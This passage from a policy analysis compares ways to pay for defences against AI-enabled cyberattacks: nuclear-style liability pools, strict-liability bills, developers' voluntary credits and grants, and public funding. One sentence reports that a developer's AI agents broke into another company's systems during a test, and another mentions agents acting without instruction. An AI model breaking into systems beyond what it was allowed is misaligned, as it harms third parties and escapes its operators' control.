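Under an exhaustion threshold, the responsible company must spend everything it has before the pool pays. This works like a very large deductible and avoids the Price-Anderson result, in which the company that caused the accident pays no more than the others in the pool. But it bankrupts the developer, which Friedman worries could be harmful if the company were close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous competitor bought its models and hired its staff. The pool could instead begin paying above a fixed sum or after the developer had paid a set percentage of what it could afford, or an official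 could decide case by case. Each alternative weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, so Friedman would treat the pool's money as a loan that the developer must repay.

### Putting the government behind the pool

Two other proposals give the government a larger role. Renee Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* argues that AI harms are too varied and unpredictable for insurers to price in the usual way. It proposes government-backed insurance similar to Price-Anderson, with a pricing model and public oversight. Henson's examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving cars, so the scheme would cover much more than the rare disasters that concern Trout and Friedman.

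CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, and to introduce it in stages. Developers' own insurance would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government. CSIS endorses the outline of a plan published in July 2026 by a group that included insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. That plan calls for about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Some members of the group work for companies that would pay into the pool, so the size they suggest deserves scrutiny.

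The proposal is staged because nobody yet has good data on how often AI causes losses or how large they are. CSIS proposes building a national database of AI incidents first and setting the amounts afterwards. It also proposes that Congress define in advance which kinds of failure count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. Clear definitions could help prevent disputes like the one that followed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024.

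Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think such worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a government guarantee is worth something to a developer from the day it is given, even if no accident follows. If the developer doesn't pay for it, taxpayers are subsidizing the developer, as critics say they do through the nuclear liability cap.

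### Deciding who is liable in the first place

A pool pays only what a developer owes, so it needs a rule that makes developers liable. Friedman says that if courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals have little reason to fear the shared bill. Price-Anderson placed all liability on reactor owners, but US law has no such rule for AI. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim would have to prove that the developer had been careless, and there is little agreement on what careful development requires.

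Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where even great care leaves a serious risk, and Weil thinks training and releasing advanced AI belongs in the same class. For disasters so large that nobody could ever collect damages, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a one-in-five chance of a minor accident of the same kind. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. If the developer owed an extra $5 billion after the minor accident, its expected liability would also rise by $1 billion, so it would take the larger danger into account. However,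 a court would have to estimate both probabilities, which would be difficult.

A model bill for US states turns strict liability into legal text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, which the campaign group published in July 2026, would apply when a frontier model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
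- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

A developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care or that the model had acted unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those involving modified versions. The bill exempts cloud providers, universities and businesses that only use a model, although victims could still sue them under other laws.

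The ARCH Act does not create a pool, because companies share liability only if they helped to build the model that caused the harm. Although the bill does not cap liability, it also does not require insurance, so a developer worth $10 billion would still have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. However, the bill would supply the rule that Friedman's pool needs, and a state could pass both.

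The nearest equivalent in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft that followed in December would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to, but it fits less well when a criminal asks a model to help with an attack, because the model has then done what its user intended.

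Other lawmakers are trying to close the same gap. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew its own proposal for AI liability rules in 2025 and that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive it.

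### What five developers could pay

Suppose Congress adopted both a liability rule and a pool on the nuclear model. Five developers each carry $1 billion of private insurance and commit to a retrospective premium of up to $5 billion. If one of them causes a catastrophe, its insurer pays $1 billion and the five companies together pay $25 billion, for a total of $26 billion. The other four insurance policies pay nothing, because each covers only accidents caused by its holder.

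| Disaster of the same size as | Damage | Share that $26 billion would cover | Premium each developer would need to cover it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | $90 billion | 29% | $17.8 billion |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 21% | $24.8 billion |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.16% | $3.2 trillion |

Such a pool would be larger than the nuclear industry's but would cover only about a fifth of the losses from another Katrina. If the companies are rich enough, they could conceivably fund a pool that covers all of those losses, but not one that covers the losses from a pandemic. Taxpayers or victims will bear nearly all of the cost of a disaster on that scale, whatever the law provides.

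Even $26 billion is optimistic. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt and unable to pay its $5 billion, leaving $21 billion. The government could require every member to set aside collateral, but that would tie up money that retrospective premiums are supposed to leave free. The example also assumes that each developer can buy $1 billion of insurance, more than three times the coverage OpenAI reportedly has.

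We can use the same numbers to estimate the companies' incentive to monitor each other. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of causing a Katrina-sized disaster, and pressure from the others could halve that chance. The expected harm would fall by $625 million a year, and the other four would each expect to save $25 million a year, or $100 million in total. That would pay for a good deal of auditing, though each company would be tempted to leave the auditing to the other three.

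### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Of the industries that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) examines, it finds civilian nuclear power the closest to frontier AI, because a single failure in either could cause more damage than ordinary means of compensation could cover. But it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

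A pool with fewer members depends more on each one paying. If the owner of one of the 95 reactors fails to pay for it, the nuclear pool loses about 1% of its money. The pool in the example above would lose 19% if one developer failed to pay. But members of a small pool have more reason to monitor each other, because each has more to lose from another's accident.

The pool's members might struggle to monitor each other. All operating US reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, so an engineer from one plant knows roughly what to look for at another, and the industry's peer-inspection body relies on this. Frontier developers build their models in different ways and compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival company would see their trade secrets. Outside inspectors could avoid this problem, but the pool would then make less use of the companies' own expertise, which is central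 to Friedman's case.

AI accidents may also be harder to contain than nuclear ones. Radiation comes from a particular plant, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once, as CSIS warns. If several developers' models had the same flaw, they might all owe damages at the same time, and the pool would need money from the companies it was meant to rescue. The pool could also face long disputes over whether it should pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disagreement over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should get.

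An AI liability pool would also struggle to include every developer. Commercial reactor owners in the United States must join the nuclear pool as a condition of their licence, but a company abroad can publish an open-weight AI model without joining any pool. If criminals used that model to attack American hospitals, a pool limited to members' own accidents would pay nothing. Extending the pool to cover outsiders would make members pay for harm from models they had no power to inspect.

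For defenders, the most important limitation of liability is that it does not pay for prevention. The threat of paying damages may lead developers to build safer models, and insurers might fund some research, but neither group is likely to fund volunteers who maintain free software. Congress could change this by requiring pool members to spend part of their commitment on prevention. If each of the five developers paid 1% of its $5 billion commitment each year, defenders would receive $250 million annually. This requirement would be a levy, and Congress would have to choose its base and rate.

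## The voluntary position: developers should give grants, credits and early access

In 2026 AI developers and their partners promised defenders about $1.3 billion, though no law required them to. That is roughly five times the $250 million a year that such a levy would raise. Very little of what they promised is cash. Most is use of the developers' own models, which supporters of the voluntary position think can help a defender more than money.

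### Acting before attackers catch up

A developer knows what a new model can do before anyone outside the company does, and decides who gets the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale and offered it to organisations that look after important software. As Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this gave those organisations time to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached criminals.

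OpenAI has taken the same approach. Its president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. He concedes that the defenders' head start is short, because open-weight models with cyber capabilities are only a few months behind.

The timing of early access matters. If attackers get an equivalent model 17 weeks after defenders do, a software company that needs two weeks to scan its code and ten to repair it will finish with five weeks to spare. If the company gets access 13 weeks late, attackers will have eight weeks to exploit flaws it has not yet fixed.

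Supporters doubt that a government could act that quickly. New York's climate Superfund law, passed in 2024, is still being challenged in court. By contrast, OpenAI promised $1 billion of help to defenders about two months after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, which does not depend on either company's account of the danger, also urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within the next few months. That supports the case for speed, although a government could also act quickly if it already had a fund to draw on.

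The other part of the argument is that a model can do some of the work. Brockman asked one of OpenAI's publicly available models to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, changing settings he would not have known how to configure. A water company's control system is much harder to repair than a simple website, but the company is also less likely to have staff who could do the job unaided.

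OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* lists two advantages that defenders have over attackers. They can show a model their own source code, and they can use a frontier model while attackers are limited to open-weight ones. Defenders of free software have only the second advantage, since anyone can read the code. Early access is therefore more useful to a project like curl than to a bank with private software, provided the project has people to act on the results.

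Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free-software projects. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) writes that only organisations with large budgets could afford the best security tools in the past, and that maintainers will adopt the new ones widely only if they are free. His foundation receives money from Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but he represents the maintainers who do the repairs.

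Early access can also help in fields other than software. In May 2026 OpenAI offered a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers of biological defences and to US government partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

### What each programme offers

**OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program** began in 2023 with $1 million for projects that use AI to defend computer systems. Grants started at $10,000, in cash or credits, according to a listing of the *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* on an effective altruism website. In February 2026 OpenAI shifted the programme towards large-scale use of its own models, according to a notice reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, and committed another $10 million, all in credits. It wanted teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in free software and critical infrastructure, according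 to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. One of the first recipients was Socket, a company that blocks malicious software packages, according to an announcement on the grants site Granted AI.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money and work with maintainers who have more security reports than they can handle. AWS, which gave $2.5 million, says Alpha-Omega has used earlier grants to hire full-time security engineers and pay for audits, which credits could not do. Alpha-Omega is an intermediary between the donors and the projects, but the donors still have a say in which projects get help.

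**Project Glasswing** is the programme through which Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for the length of the preview. It also gave $4 million in cash, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used free programs. The foundation used its share to start an initiative on responsible AI that will run for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million.

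Anthropic announced the $35 million **Defender Advantage Fund** in August 2026. The fund consists entirely of credits for organisations that help maintainers secure free software. They can use them to repair known flaws in popular projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, or to try designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic chooses the recipients and planned to begin with a few large grants.

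OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes by far the largest programme. The company committed $1 billion in September and aimed for recipients to use it within six months. Priority goes to US water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and maintainers of free software. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many of these organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. Applicants describe what they protect, and OpenAI decides who gets help. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

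It is hard to tell what the $1 billion consists of. OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access to its security models and in another as access plus training, technical support and partnerships. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) treats it as credits. OpenAI has since offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government, and in December it announced up to $25 million in credits with AWS. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*, each eligible AWS customer will get $50,000 to spend on OpenAI's security models by 31 March 2027, so the full $25 million would be enough for 500 customers.

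The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, gained access to large resources when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the foundation's resilience work, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Its AI Resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money would pay for the defences that this debate is mainly about. On 1 October the foundation's home page still listed that June post as its latest news on AI resilience.

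The foundation has committed $25 billion over the long term, to be split between resilience and medical research, but has not published a schedule. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to spend at least $1 billion in the first year on those two areas plus jobs and community programmes. Within medical research, it was already supporting more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets alone by September, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) in *Public Data for Health*.

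| Programme | Cash | Credits or subsidised access | Status when last announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | Part of $1 million | Part of $1 million | Open to applications |
| The same programme, February 2026 | None | $10 million | Promised, with some recipients chosen |
| Linux Foundation grants, March 2026 | $12.5 million | None | Promised |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | $4 million | Up to $100 million | Cash paid, some credits provided |
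| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme, June 2026 | Over $130 million | None | Not yet final |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | None | $35 million | Promised |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | Unclear | $1 billion, perhaps including training and support | Promised |
| OpenAI and AWS credits, December 2026 | None | Up to $25 million | Promised |

The 2026 programmes add up to about $147 million in cash and $1.17 billion in credits and other help, although the AWS credits may be part of OpenAI's $1 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the cash would come from the OpenAI Foundation. The companies themselves account for $16.5 million of the cash, of which donors have described only Anthropic's $4 million as already paid.

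### What a credit costs the giver

A credit's face value is what the same use would cost a paying customer. During Project Glasswing, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. A project that had the model read 100 million tokens of code and write 4 million tokens of findings and repairs would use $3,000 of credit.

Anthropic would spend less than that to provide the service. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, so each dollar of sales cost about 56 cents to deliver. At that rate, the $3,000 scan would cost Anthropic about $1,680. Third-quarter figures from another research firm, Sacra, are similar. Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. But that spending covers more than serving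 customers, so it can't be used to calculate the exact cost of a credit.

Unused credits cost the developer almost nothing. If participants used 60% of the $100 million in credits promised under Glasswing, they would cost Anthropic about $34 million, at 56 cents per dollar of credit. A six-month deadline makes credits more likely to go unused, because a small water company may need most of that time to get approval and train someone.

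A discount can cost the developer even less. OpenAI gives every verified government body half off the standard price of Daybreak Blue, its version for everyday defensive work. A city that uses $100,000 worth at the standard price therefore pays $50,000. If OpenAI's costs were similar to PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic, it would spend $56,000 to provide that service, so saving the city $50,000 would cost OpenAI $6,000.

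A credit sometimes costs the developer its full price. If JPMorganChase would have bought access to Mythos Preview anyway, Anthropic lost a dollar of revenue for each dollar of credit the bank used, and the gift paid for no extra defence. Economists would say that the gift had no additionality. A credit is also expensive when computing power is scarce, because the developer may have to turn away a paying customer to honour it. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Sacra, so it may have had little to spare.

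The $3,000 scan might be worth far more than $3,000 to a project that could never have afforded it, but the project can't use the credit to pay a maintainer, replace an old server or buy a rival's model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) says, "Credits are not maintainers." Anthropic's fund helps only projects that already have people to run the model. For a project with no one free to review findings, more scanning could add to the backlog.

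Supporters can answer that newer models also write the repairs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, was sceptical at first but told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good". If a model can do half of a maintainer's security work, credits will free up some of the time that cash would have bought. But somebody must still check each patch, and Anthropic requires a person to approve every repair its scanning service suggests. It is probably sensible to give credits for finding flaws and drafting repairs, and cash to the people who review them. The developers' programmes offer about $70 of credits and other help for every dollar of cash from the developers and their partners.

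The OpenAI Foundation has shown that grants can come without such restrictions. In October 2026 it gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community groups, averaging about $307,000 each, and left them free to use any company's AI or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These grants were for social services, the arts and local journalism, but a similar grant to a free-software project could pay for a full-time security engineer.

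### Cash compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its identifiable cash gifts to these programmes in 2026 are the $4 million from Glasswing and a share of the Linux Foundation grants. That share cannot exceed $10 million, because AWS provided $2.5 million of the grants. Anthropic's total is therefore at most $14 million, or 0.02% of a year's revenue.

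*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports about the same figure for the end of November. OpenAI's share of the Linux Foundation grants is at most $10 million, or 0.02% of that revenue. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million in grants would raise this to about 0.3%, although the foundation is a separate body and its grants don't come out of the company's sales.

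Counting credits makes the contribution much larger, at least for OpenAI. Over six months, $1 billion would be 4% of its revenue. Even if each dollar of credits cost OpenAI only 56 cents to provide, the contribution would be more than 2%, which is still serious. But that figure assumes that the whole sum is free access and that defenders use all of it.

Revenue also makes both companies look richer than they are. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, and Anthropic also had one in the third quarter. According to Sacra, Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in that quarter for matching donations to charity, which is more than all the programmes in the table combined. Some of those donations may support resilience, but no breakdown shows how much. Neither the losses nor the matching donations explain why the cash gifts are so small, because companies that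 can raise tens of billions of dollars for computing could find another $50 million for maintainers if they thought it important.

### Gifts can stop

A water company can't plan its security around a gift that may not be repeated. The AWS credits expire in March 2027, OpenAI wants recipients to use most of its $1 billion by about then, and the Glasswing credits last only as long as the preview. Software such as curl will still need maintenance after that. Zaremba himself calls resilience "a permanent discipline", which fits poorly with funding that depends on gifts being renewed.

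Supporters' best reply is that compulsory payments can stop too, as the Superfund taxes did. They can also argue that a short programme suits a short emergency, since flaws that defenders fix during their head start stay fixed. Both points have some force, but new models will find new flaws, and defenders will need help again. Superfund also had a reserve to draw on when its taxes lapsed, which none of the credit programmes has.

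A developer can solve this problem without a law by signing a multi-year contract or endowing an independent body. An endowment of $500 million that paid out 4% a year would give maintainers $20 million annually, regardless of the donor's profits. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion could support such a commitment if the foundation fixed how much would go to resilience and when.

### Rivals can decline to give

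Three of the seven donors to the Linux Foundation grants are frontier developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. Yet a company that publishes an open-weight model can add as much to the maintainers' work as the donors do, and it benefits from safer software whether or not it contributes.

Voluntary giving hardly puts donors at a competitive disadvantage at present, because they give so little cash. If Anthropic gave 1% of its revenue, or $680 million a year, a rival that gave nothing could spend the same amount on chips or lower prices. The voluntary approach therefore works best for contributions that are cheap for the giver, and works less well as the sums approach what defenders might need. Companies could agree to give at the same rate, but any of them could withdraw.

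Supporters reply that a liability pool or a US levy would miss many of the same rivals. They could add that a developer's gift helps even when an attacker uses another developer's model, because no attacker can exploit a flaw once it is repaired. This is a good argument for funding repairs, but it doesn't explain why the most generous developers should bear the cost for the others.

### The giver chooses who gets help

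Developers decide which organisations to help, in which countries and on what terms. OpenAI began with American defenders and said it would extend its programme to partner countries later. Europe got access to Anthropic's Mythos only after what The Next Web calls a standoff. A hospital in a country that neither company favours has no right to receive help and nowhere to appeal, even if the same attackers threaten it.

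Some of this control is reasonable, because somebody has to check that the user is not a criminal. Anthropic has reduced the risk by building Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into security products that give customers suggested patches or alerts without letting them question the model directly. More organisations can then benefit from the model without Anthropic having to trust each of them with it.

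Developers don't need to control grants as they control access, because a maintainer's salary doesn't give anyone the means to attack a power station. A developer could keep vetting users itself and let an independent board distribute its money. The Linux Foundation grants partly follow this model, although the donors also help to run Alpha-Omega. A developer that chooses recipients itself may favour likely customers or allies, or may not know which projects matter most.

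The developers also do not claim that their gifts are enough. When the Linux Foundation announced the $12.5 million, Kroah-Hartman, whose colleagues stood to benefit from it, said that grant funding alone would not solve the problem. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations supported an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It asks frontier developers for access, practical support and "significant funding", but does not specify an amount. It also asks governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or money to protect themselves.

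## The public-funding position: defence should be paid from general taxation

Supporters of public funding want governments to pay for nearly all of the defences, not only for essential services that lack money. They argue that a country should fund protection against AI misuse as it funds policing. If a burglar uses a crowbar, the police investigate at public expense, and nobody bills the crowbar's manufacturer.

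Public money also avoids two problems with the other proposals. A government can pay for repairs to curl without working out whose model found the bugs or who might have exploited them. And if a public programme refuses to help a hospital, the hospital can complain to its elected representatives, which wouldn't help if OpenAI had refused.

### Everyone benefits from security

*Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, argues that markets undersupply public goods and that the federal government should fund defensive technology before attackers have the matching capability. Its examples include AI-assisted vaccine discovery and software that automatically rewrites insecure code. On this argument, a charge on developers would make one small group pay for something that benefits everyone.

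In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, turned IFP's approach into a list of measures. Most of the money for resilience would come from the taxpayer:

- Congress would give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens.
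- Congress would also pay for stocks of respirators and medicines, and for factories that stand ready to make more.

They suggest "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort to use AI to find and patch flaws in free software, but they leave open who would pay for the computing. None of their resilience measures relies on a levy. The two measures with a price would cost $164 million a year in total, or about 50 cents per American.

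The public-goods argument shows that some defences must be funded collectively, but not who should fund them. Lighthouses are the textbook public good, yet commercial ships pay for Britain's through a levy called light dues. IFP also accepts much of the polluter-pays account of the problem. Its 2025 paper warns that developers' incentives to prevent misuse could be tiny compared with the risks their technology imposes on the public, which is the usual argument for a corrective charge.

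### AI helps defenders too

A charge on AI also discourages uses that make other people safer. In two pilots, the British government used frontier models to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). People who depend on those systems benefit without buying anything from an AI company.

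If the government put a 5% charge on model use and developers passed it on, a hospital group that spends $2 million a year on AI security scans would have to pay another $100,000 or do about 5% less scanning. An exemption for verified defenders would help the hospitals, but it might not cover an engineer who uses an ordinary chatbot to check a small charity's website.

This is a good reason to design a charge carefully, but not clearly a reason to have none. We can't tell how many attacks the 1,000 repairs prevented, because criminals might never have found most of those flaws.

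### Competitors who would not pay

Fist and colleagues warn that without an international agreement, regulation could put US developers at a disadvantage, particularly against Chinese ones. They also want to avoid policies that systematically penalise more cautious companies and countries. They are writing about rules for AI research, but a levy raises the same worry, since an American developer would pay it and a foreign publisher of open-weight models might not. Faivre and Cen, who favour some AI taxes, accept that such taxes could hurt innovation and competitiveness. They add that a tax on electricity or water could push companies to move computing abroad.

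The risk of losing customers to Chinese models depends on the size of the charge. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $118 billion a year at recent rates. A charge of $164 million would take 0.14% of that revenue. A customer who spends $1,000 a month would pay about $1.40 more, which is unlikely to make anyone switch. A charge of $10 billion would take 8.5%, or $85 a month from the same customer, and some customers would probably leave.

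A government can reduce the disadvantage by charging foreign companies on their sales in its market, as it does with sales taxes, but this doesn't work for models that people download for free.

### Other people's mistakes

AI developers did not write most of the faulty software that attackers exploit, so they can object to paying for other companies' neglect. In October 2026, a set of flaws called PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline, according to Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026).

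Suppose a software vendor saves $2 million by skipping security tests, and the flaws it ships later cost $5 million to repair. Whether AI developers or taxpayers pay for the repairs, the vendor keeps its $2 million and has no reason to test its next product. The argument from shared blame therefore lends little support to public funding. It better supports making vendors liable for defects, or charging them alongside AI developers.

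Criminals deserve more of the blame than either, but a government can collect only from those it catches. The US Crime Victims Fund uses fines and other penalties to pay for compensation and support. The fund's recent history illustrates another objection to a levy.

### Spending tied to a revenue source

Earmarking means setting aside the revenue from a tax for a particular purpose. Its weakness is that revenue and need can move in different directions. The Crime Victims Fund, for example, depends on fines and penalties, but victims don't need less help in a year when the government collects fewer fines. In its draft *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee makes $1.95 billion available from the fund for fiscal 2027 but expresses concern about whether it can keep supporting victims. The committee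 tells the Justice Department to keep reminding its lawyers that they can direct penalties into the fund.

An AI levy could fail in the same way. A 1% charge on $100 billion of frontier developers' revenue would raise $1 billion. If customers then moved 30% of their spending to open-weight models outside the levy, it would raise only $700 million. Criminals would use the same free models, so defenders might need $1.5 billion by then. If revenue instead doubled, the fund would receive $2 billion whether or not defenders had a good use for it.

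Advocates of a levy can answer that the government should set the budget first and adjust the rate each year. To raise $1.5 billion from the remaining $70 billion of revenue, it would charge 2.1%. This works as long as the taxed companies keep a large share of the market. Developers would also lose some of the predictability they would want from a levy, since their rate would rise because of rivals' models.

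Earmarking does not guarantee that the money will be spent, as Superfund's long dependence on appropriations showed. General taxation lets a government borrow or move money when the need is greatest, if it chooses to.

### What governments spend now

Britain has recently chosen to pay for AI cyber defence with public money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £130 million for it in October. A National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents to improve the country's defences will receive £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British companies. The other £70 million will set up a centre to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan points out that the announcement did not say when the tools would be in use or how much they would do without human oversight.

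The security spending, including biosecurity and the AI Security Institute, comes to £415 million. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) puts the whole AI package at more than £700 million, much of it for British technology companies.

US spending on CAISI is far smaller. Much of its quoted budget is an authorisation, which permits spending up to a limit but provides no money until Congress passes an appropriation.

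| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK cyber defence | £130 million | Announced for the October 2026 Budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced for the October 2026 Budget |
| UK biosecurity | £165 million | Announced for the October 2026 Budget |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the administration |
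| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million a year | Authorisation in the Great American AI Act draft |

The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

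The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, contains the larger figure, $300 million over three years according to Cybersecurity Dive. The act was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with state laws. In July the sponsors introduced the part covering audits and transparency reports as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

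Even the $300 million would not pay maintainers or replace hospitals' old servers, because CAISI evaluates models and writes voluntary standards. Its budget goes more towards understanding the danger than protecting against it. The British cyber money comes closer to paying for defence, although somebody still has to fix the vulnerabilities a centre finds.

Neither country relies purely on the taxpayer. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, while the government is putting in £100 million. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI keep licence fees from the organisations that audit developers, according to Roll Call. Developers would hire those auditors, so they would probably end up paying the fees.

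### Small budgets that change every year

Supporters of a levy reply that governments could already have paid for this defence but have mostly offered small sums that depend on annual decisions. CAISI's appropriation is for "up to" $10 million, so the centre could receive less. FedScoop reported that the centre had no formal authorisation from Congress when the draft Great American AI Act appeared. The draft would provide it, but the centre's powers would expire three years after the law took effect.

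The administration's request shows how uneven the support can be. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), it would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million but cut the budget of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, not counting projects that individual members of Congress requested. The Senate committee was still publishing its draft in November, after fiscal 2027 had begun.

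The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American infrastructure against cyberattacks, lost a significant part of its staff under President Trump, according to CyberScoop. Lawmakers responded with an instruction, attached to a funding bill, that the agency keep the staff they were paying for.

This is strong evidence against relying on annual budgets but weaker evidence for a levy. A Congress that won't spend $100 million on CAISI might not pass a tax on AI companies either, and the Superfund taxes lapsed for more than 25 years. Either source would be more dependable if Congress committed money for several years at once. Britain's package shows that a government can find substantial sums without a new tax when ministers consider the danger urgent.

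### A subsidy for private gain

The more basic reply is that public funding can let developers profit from releases that leave society worse off. A model release might earn its developer $300 million and oblige everyone else to spend an extra $400 million on security. If taxpayers cover the $400 million, the developer has a strong financial incentive to go ahead, even though society loses unless the release brings other benefits worth at least $100 million.

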